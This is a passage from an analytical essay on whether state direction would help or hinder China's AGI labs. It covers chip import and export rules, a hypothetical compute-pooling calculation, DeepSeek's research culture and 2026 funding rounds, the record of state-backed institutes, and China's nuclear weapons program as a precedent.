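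By August ByteDance and Tencent had about 10,000 H200s each. Washington had cleared them for up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted the rest kept outside the mainland, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). In early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval.

An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so those 600,000 chips equal more than a quarter of China's official AI capacity in June. Beijing could have added that much compute by approving the imports, without a merger, a grid or a new institute. This is strong evidence that the government's current priorities slow the labs down, but weaker evidence about a state-directed effort, because a government that put AGI first might have let the chips in. Even then, officials would still worry about depending on an American supplier, and Huawei would still be lobbying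 them.

### Whether domestic chips pay off later

The best defense of Beijing's policy is that China can lose access to American chips, and in November 2026 it lost access to many of them. New American rules that took effect on November 19 bar data centers outside the United States from selling significant computing power to Chinese clients without a license. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate that overseas centers supplied roughly 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese firms. Nvidia has also stopped shipping H200s to China.

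The effects came quickly. Zhipu has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot warned that its major release cycles could lengthen from six months to more than a year, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Tencent may move as much as half of its 2027 Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers. A lab that has already struggled through its first training runs on Huawei chips should find such a switch easier, and Huawei has had longer to fix its software. On this view, the 2025 delay reduced the risk of a longer one later.

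State direction appears to have added little computing power so far. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, is running at 98% of capacity, and Kok and colleagues report that buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of over a year for the latest chips. TSMC in Taiwan has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers. Industry executives see no guarantee that domestic chips will close the gap with Nvidia.

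The insurance argument also doesn't explain the stockpile in Hong Kong. Installing 600,000 H200s in mainland data centers would have provided insurance too, since Washington can't easily take them back. And if Chinese factories can already sell nearly everything they make, the imports would have displaced few of their sales this year. Beijing may have been protecting future demand for Chinese chips, or worrying about security flaws in American ones, a reason it has also given.

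The new rules strengthen one argument for state direction, which is that the state could assign compute to the most capable teams. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, expects a fight over scarce domestic compute in which Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu do best because they own data centers, while Moonshot and MiniMax have to rent from their rivals. State allocation could speed up the start-ups if officials picked the right ones.

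### A hypothetical comparison

A made-up example shows how these effects trade off. Suppose a private lab has 50,000 chips and runs them at 40% of their theoretical speed. That gives it as much compute as 20,000 of those chips at full speed. A state pool has 200,000 domestic chips, each half as fast, and runs them at only 25% of their theoretical speed because they are of different types and spread across several sites. Its compute equals 25,000 of the private lab's chips at full speed, so it has four times as many chips but only 1.25 times as much compute.

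Algorithms keep improving while the state sets up the pool. "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so the same result takes a sixth of the compute a year later. If the state project's research makes no progress during the reorganization while the private lab's continues at that rate, the break-even delay in years is ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(6).

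| Hypothetical case | State pool's compute relative to the lab's | Break-even delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pool at 25% use | 1.25 times | About six weeks |
| Pool at 40% use | 2 times | About four and a half months |
| Pool at 25% use, lab loses 30% of its compute | 1.8 times | About four months |
| Pool at 20% use | Equal | None |

The result depends heavily on how well the pool runs. Raising its utilization from 25% to 40% triples the delay the project can tolerate, and below 20% the pool does worse than the lab it was meant to beat. The third case models a lab that loses its overseas computing power, and shows why the November rules make pooling more attractive than it was in the summer.

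Assuming a complete standstill is too pessimistic, because Moonshot releases its models' weights and Chinese labs publish many of their methods, so a state project could borrow much of what it missed. If it recovered half of the lost progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, every break-even delay in the table would double. Borrowing works best while the private labs are still running and publishing, since a project that absorbed them all would have mainly foreign research left to borrow from.

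## What state control does to research: DeepSeek and the state-backed institutes

The break-even delays above hold only if a state project's researchers would do as well as a private lab's once the reorganization was over. People who doubt this usually cite DeepSeek, which became China's best-known lab without state direction, while government-funded institutes that had started on large models years earlier fell behind.

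### DeepSeek's first two years

Liang Wenfeng made his fortune in quantitative trading, in which computer models decide what to buy and sell. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, bought AI chips for this work, and in 2021 it began building a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100s. The next year, the US government stopped Nvidia from selling that chip to China. In 2023 Liang set up DeepSeek as a separate company to pursue AGI. According to The Information, DeepSeek relied entirely on Liang's personal wealth until spring 2026.

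Liang described how the lab worked in two interviews with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, in 2023 and 2024. He hired mostly recent graduates and doctoral students from Chinese universities and cared little about experience. Researchers picked their own problems and could use the computing cluster without asking for approval. One of the lab's main inventions, multi-head latent attention, began as a young researcher's own idea. DeepSeek formed a team that spent months making it work.

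A language model normally stores a large set of numbers for every earlier word in a conversation so that it can refer back to that word. Latent attention saves memory by storing a compressed version. According to DeepSeek's May 2024 paper on its V2 model, this storage was 93% smaller than in the lab's previous model. Training cost 42.5% less, largely because V2 uses only part of the network for each word. The final training run of V3, released that December, took about 2.8 million chip-hours. DeepSeek put the cost of that run at $5.6 million, excluding salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips.

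DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. For an experimental version, R1-Zero, the researchers skipped the usual step of training the model on worked solutions and rewarded it mainly for correct final answers. Its score on a hard American high-school math contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. OpenAI had shown four months before R1's release that reasoning models were possible but kept its method secret.

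On the day of R1's release, Liang attended a symposium held by Premier Li Qiang, and on February 17 he was among the business leaders who met Xi Jinping. By then DeepSeek had already done its most famous work. Officials later encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei chips, and R2 was delayed.

But the freedom Liang described was mostly freedom from customers and investors. In the 2023 interview, he said venture capital funds were reluctant to pay for pure research because they eventually needed to sell their shares. A government could in principle be more patient than those funds and let researchers choose what to work on. DeepSeek is also only one success, and many other Chinese start-ups that were just as free of state direction achieved much less.

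The way DeepSeek got its money and chips makes it hard to believe that the company is a success for the state, though some people count it as one. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, put it beside Sputnik as a "shining star" of the kind that a party-state can produce by mobilizing massive resources. The state's clearest contribution was education. A 2025 Hoover Institution study of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers found that more than half had only ever studied and worked in China, where the leading universities are public.

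### Public money on Liang's terms

DeepSeek no longer depends on a hedge fund's money. The Information reported in June 2026 that alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model led the company to raise funds. Another reason, according to Fortune (2026), was that rivals were using stock options to poach its researchers, so it needed to make itself more attractive. Private labs can evidently have trouble keeping people too.

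In May, the state seemed likely to lead DeepSeek's funding round. *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) named the government's main chip fund as lead investor. But when the deal closed in June, Liang was the largest backer, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). A much larger round followed in October.

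Most of the amounts below come from 郑 (2026), *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. The figures for the national AI fund's October contribution and the state shares come from the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, which was relaying an American report. DeepSeek has not confirmed the terms.

| | June 2026 round | October 2026 round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total raised | About 51 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
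| Liang | About 20 billion | None reported |
| Tencent | About 10 billion | About 10 billion |
| CATL (batteries) and related funds | About 5 billion | About 10 billion |
| National AI fund | About 1 billion | About 1 billion |
| Share from all state investors | About 2% | About 27% |
| Company's value afterwards | 330–400 billion yuan | About 615.5 billion yuan |

In June, outside investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, give up voting rights and accept a five-year lock-up. The only exception was the national AI fund, which invested directly and kept its votes, as The Decoder also reports. The October investors also got no votes through their partnership, although they included the state-owned telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom.

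Company records from November 17 show that the national AI fund has little voting power in DeepSeek. 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026) lists the five largest shareholders. A partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en holds 49.7%, Liang directly holds 25.6%, two investor partnerships hold 17.3% and 7.0%, and the fund holds 0.39%. Liang owns 99% of the company that manages both investor partnerships. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) cites an estimate that Liang's direct and indirect holdings total about 67.4%.

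If the reported 27% is right, state investors together hold an economic interest of just under 5% in DeepSeek, nearly all of it non-voting. They also had little say over the terms. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, reports that DeepSeek vetted its investors and left almost no room for negotiation. At least one state investor stayed out because its own rules didn't allow it to invest through such a structure. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that DeepSeek had suspended the talks in July, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of remarks to earlier investors.

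So DeepSeek is still privately controlled, though its funding is now only partly private. Liang told investors that the company would put research ahead of short-term sales, keep releasing open models and keep pursuing AGI.

The state can still use its money to influence what DeepSeek builds. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different* (2026) that the national AI fund invests much as a big internet platform does, to tie companies into its own ecosystem. If DeepSeek tunes its widely used models for Chinese chips, more developers will want those chips. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, to Huawei's processors. But that was two months before the fund invested, so officials evidently didn't need shares to bring it about. They may soon have another way to influence the company, because DeepSeek is preparing to list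 in Shanghai in 2027, according to *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026), and a listing there needs regulators' approval.

Moonshot has also taken state money. Cheng (2026), in *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups*, reported in May that China Mobile and funds linked to the Beijing and Shanghai governments had become shareholders. That summer Moonshot raised more than $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion in a round led by the national AI fund and others, according to a 36Kr Japan report quoted in SignalBase's *Top recently funded startups in United States, week of 2026-08-03* (2026). Neither report gives the size of the fund's stake, but the whole $3.5 billion would have bought only about 10% of the company, and the fund shared the round with other investors.

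State money is also getting harder to avoid. Lazarus reports that in April, China's economic planning agency told Moonshot, ByteDance and another lab, StepFun, not to take American capital without permission. Washington had already barred American investors from backing Chinese AI companies.

### What the institutes did

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) was ahead of nearly every private lab in China when it began training large models. The science ministry and the Beijing city government backed its founding in November 2018, with Tsinghua University, Peking University and local companies as partners. In June 2021 it unveiled Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Those counts overstate Wu Dao's advantage, because it used only a fraction of its parameters for any one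 word, while GPT-3 used all of them. Wu Dao never became a widely used product, but a state-backed team was working at this scale two years before DeepSeek existed.

BAAI has since broadened its work. Its BGE models, which help search systems find relevant text, are very popular with developers. Emu3, from 2024, handles text, images and video in a single model, RoboBrain is for controlling robots, and the FlagOS software helps models run on different makers' chips. FlagOS is a sensible project for a public institute, because a company has little reason to give away software that makes its rivals' chips easier to use. None of these projects competes with Kimi as a general-purpose model.

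Some of the people who worked on Wu Dao went on to build private labs. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led the project, is a founder of Zhipu. Yang Zhilin worked on it before founding Moonshot in 2023. Liu Zhiyuan, another Tsinghua researcher on the project, co-founded ModelBest, which makes small models for phones and other devices.

The other two institutes have similar records. In 2021, Peng Cheng Laboratory and Huawei trained a model with 200 billion parameters on 2,048 Huawei chips. This was an early demonstration that domestic chips could train a model of that size, although it was trained on only a small fraction as much text as GPT-3. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory released Intern-S1, a model for scientific work. The lab reported that Intern-S1 beat the best closed models on a few specialized tasks, such as planning how to synthesize a molecule. But the state-backed lab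 had built the model's language component by adding scientific training to Qwen3, which came from Alibaba, a private company.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The institutes' absence from the rankings cited earlier doesn't show that the Chinese state is bad at frontier AI, because the institutes and the private labs had different aims. BAAI was supposed to support a whole research community, while DeepSeek had one goal and one owner. None of the institutes appears to have had a budget close to the 156.5 billion yuan that DeepSeek raised in five months of 2026, either.

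Researchers also move from state projects to private labs, which makes the comparison even harder. If Yang learned to train large models partly on a state project and then founded Moonshot, that project deserves some of the credit for Moonshot's success, but counting each lab's top models gives all of it to Moonshot.

However, the departures are also evidence of a weakness, because several of the people best able to build large models preferred to do so in companies once investors were willing to fund the work. A national project would have more money than BAAI did and could raise salaries, but it couldn't easily match shares in a start-up whose value might grow tenfold. The institutes' record is therefore weak evidence about what a fully funded national project could build, but somewhat better evidence that it would struggle to keep staff while private labs were hiring.

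### How control could slow research

China already uses some travel limits to keep AI staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. In March 2025, other American outlets reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. Such limits could slow research by cutting people off from foreign colleagues and by making Chinese researchers abroad wary of coming home. They could also stop American labs from hiring staff away from China. Nobody seems to have measured either effect. Since the limits already apply to private labs, a state-directed effort would lose speed only if it made them much stricter.

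Reporting lines could matter more. During a long training run, engineers constantly decide whether to restart after a fault, change the data or give up on an idea. If these decisions had to go to a ministry, thousands of chips could sit idle until it replied. Triolo warns in The Cairo Review of "gradual over-steering", in which layers of supervision accumulate until they discourage experiments. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of it in AI research.

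The available evidence is about finance. An October tally on the Sina news site lists only about 5.4 billion yuan of traceable investments by the 60-billion-yuan national AI fund in its first 21 months. The true figure is higher, because the tally had no amount for Moonshot. DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan in about four months. Public investors do seem slow, but that may be appropriate caution with public money. A research director with a fixed budget also wouldn't need the fund's approval for each experiment.

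The loss of variety is easier to put into numbers. Suppose five labs each try a different idea, and each idea has an independent 30% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A merged lab that tries only two of the five ideas has a 51% chance. To match the separate labs, the merged lab's extra compute would have to raise each idea's chance of success from 30% to about 59%.

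Chinese labs copy what works. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, uses DeepSeek's latent attention. This copying makes the labs' research approaches less independent, so a merger would destroy less variety. A state project could also preserve variety by funding five competing teams.

### The "two bombs, one satellite" precedent

The best counterexample to all this is "Two bombs, one satellite", the program that produced China's nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite. Chinese leaders still invoke it when they talk about the whole-nation system. Soviet experts left in 1960, in the middle of a famine. From 1962 a commission under Premier Zhou Enlai could order ministries, factories and institutes to work together. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964, a nuclear-armed missile in 1966 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and launched the satellite in 1970.

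China's nuclear weapons program reported to the top of the government and still moved quickly. China took 32 months to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb, while the United States had taken more than seven years. The program also pursued several lines of work at once. Some theorists began studying the hydrogen bomb while the main weapons institute was still working on the atomic one. In 1965 several groups explored different hydrogen bomb designs, and Yu Min's group found one that worked.

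Applying this to AI has two problems. The bomb program had no private competitor, so its success shows that the state could build a bomb, but not that it did so faster than someone else would have. Its scientists also couldn't leave for a start-up with better pay. A state AGI effort would have to compete with private labs for both results and staff, unless it shut them down, in which case it could no longer borrow from their work.

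How well state control works also depends on the task. Chinese physicists knew in 1964 that an atomic bomb would work, because four other countries had tested one. Guo and Xu think a party-state can achieve this kind of isolated breakthrough, but that an industrial revolution needs a long series of innovations that build on one another. They argue that China directs capital to state projects at the expense of open-ended discovery. But much of their evidence compares China with the United States on compute, data and demand, so it does little to show whether Chinese state labs would do worse than Chinese private ones.

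For a country that is behind, AGI is partly a known target. When DeepSeek developed R1, OpenAI had already shown that the result was possible, and DeepSeek had to work out how to get it. The Chinese theorists who worked on the hydrogen bomb likewise knew that it could be built but not how. On tasks like these, a state project with more chips and several competing teams might well beat a private lab short of compute.

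But this advantage shrinks as China catches up. Public Chinese models are about three months behind, so Chinese researchers can learn what is possible from only about three months of American progress, plus whatever they can guess from the American labs' unreleased work. After that, they have to decide for themselves which ideas deserve a large training run, and many of them will fail.

Success is also harder to recognize in AGI research than in a nuclear weapons program, where a test shows whether the bomb works. Researchers disagree about what would count as AGI, so officials would have to manage the project by substitutes such as benchmark scores or the number of chips or parameters. A parameter count can look impressive without a leading product behind it, as Wu Dao 2.0's did.

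Delay is also more damaging in AI than it was with nuclear weapons. China's first atomic bomb came 19 years after the American one and was still useful as a deterrent. If a state AI project took even one year to match today's best private models, anyone could probably download a better one by then.
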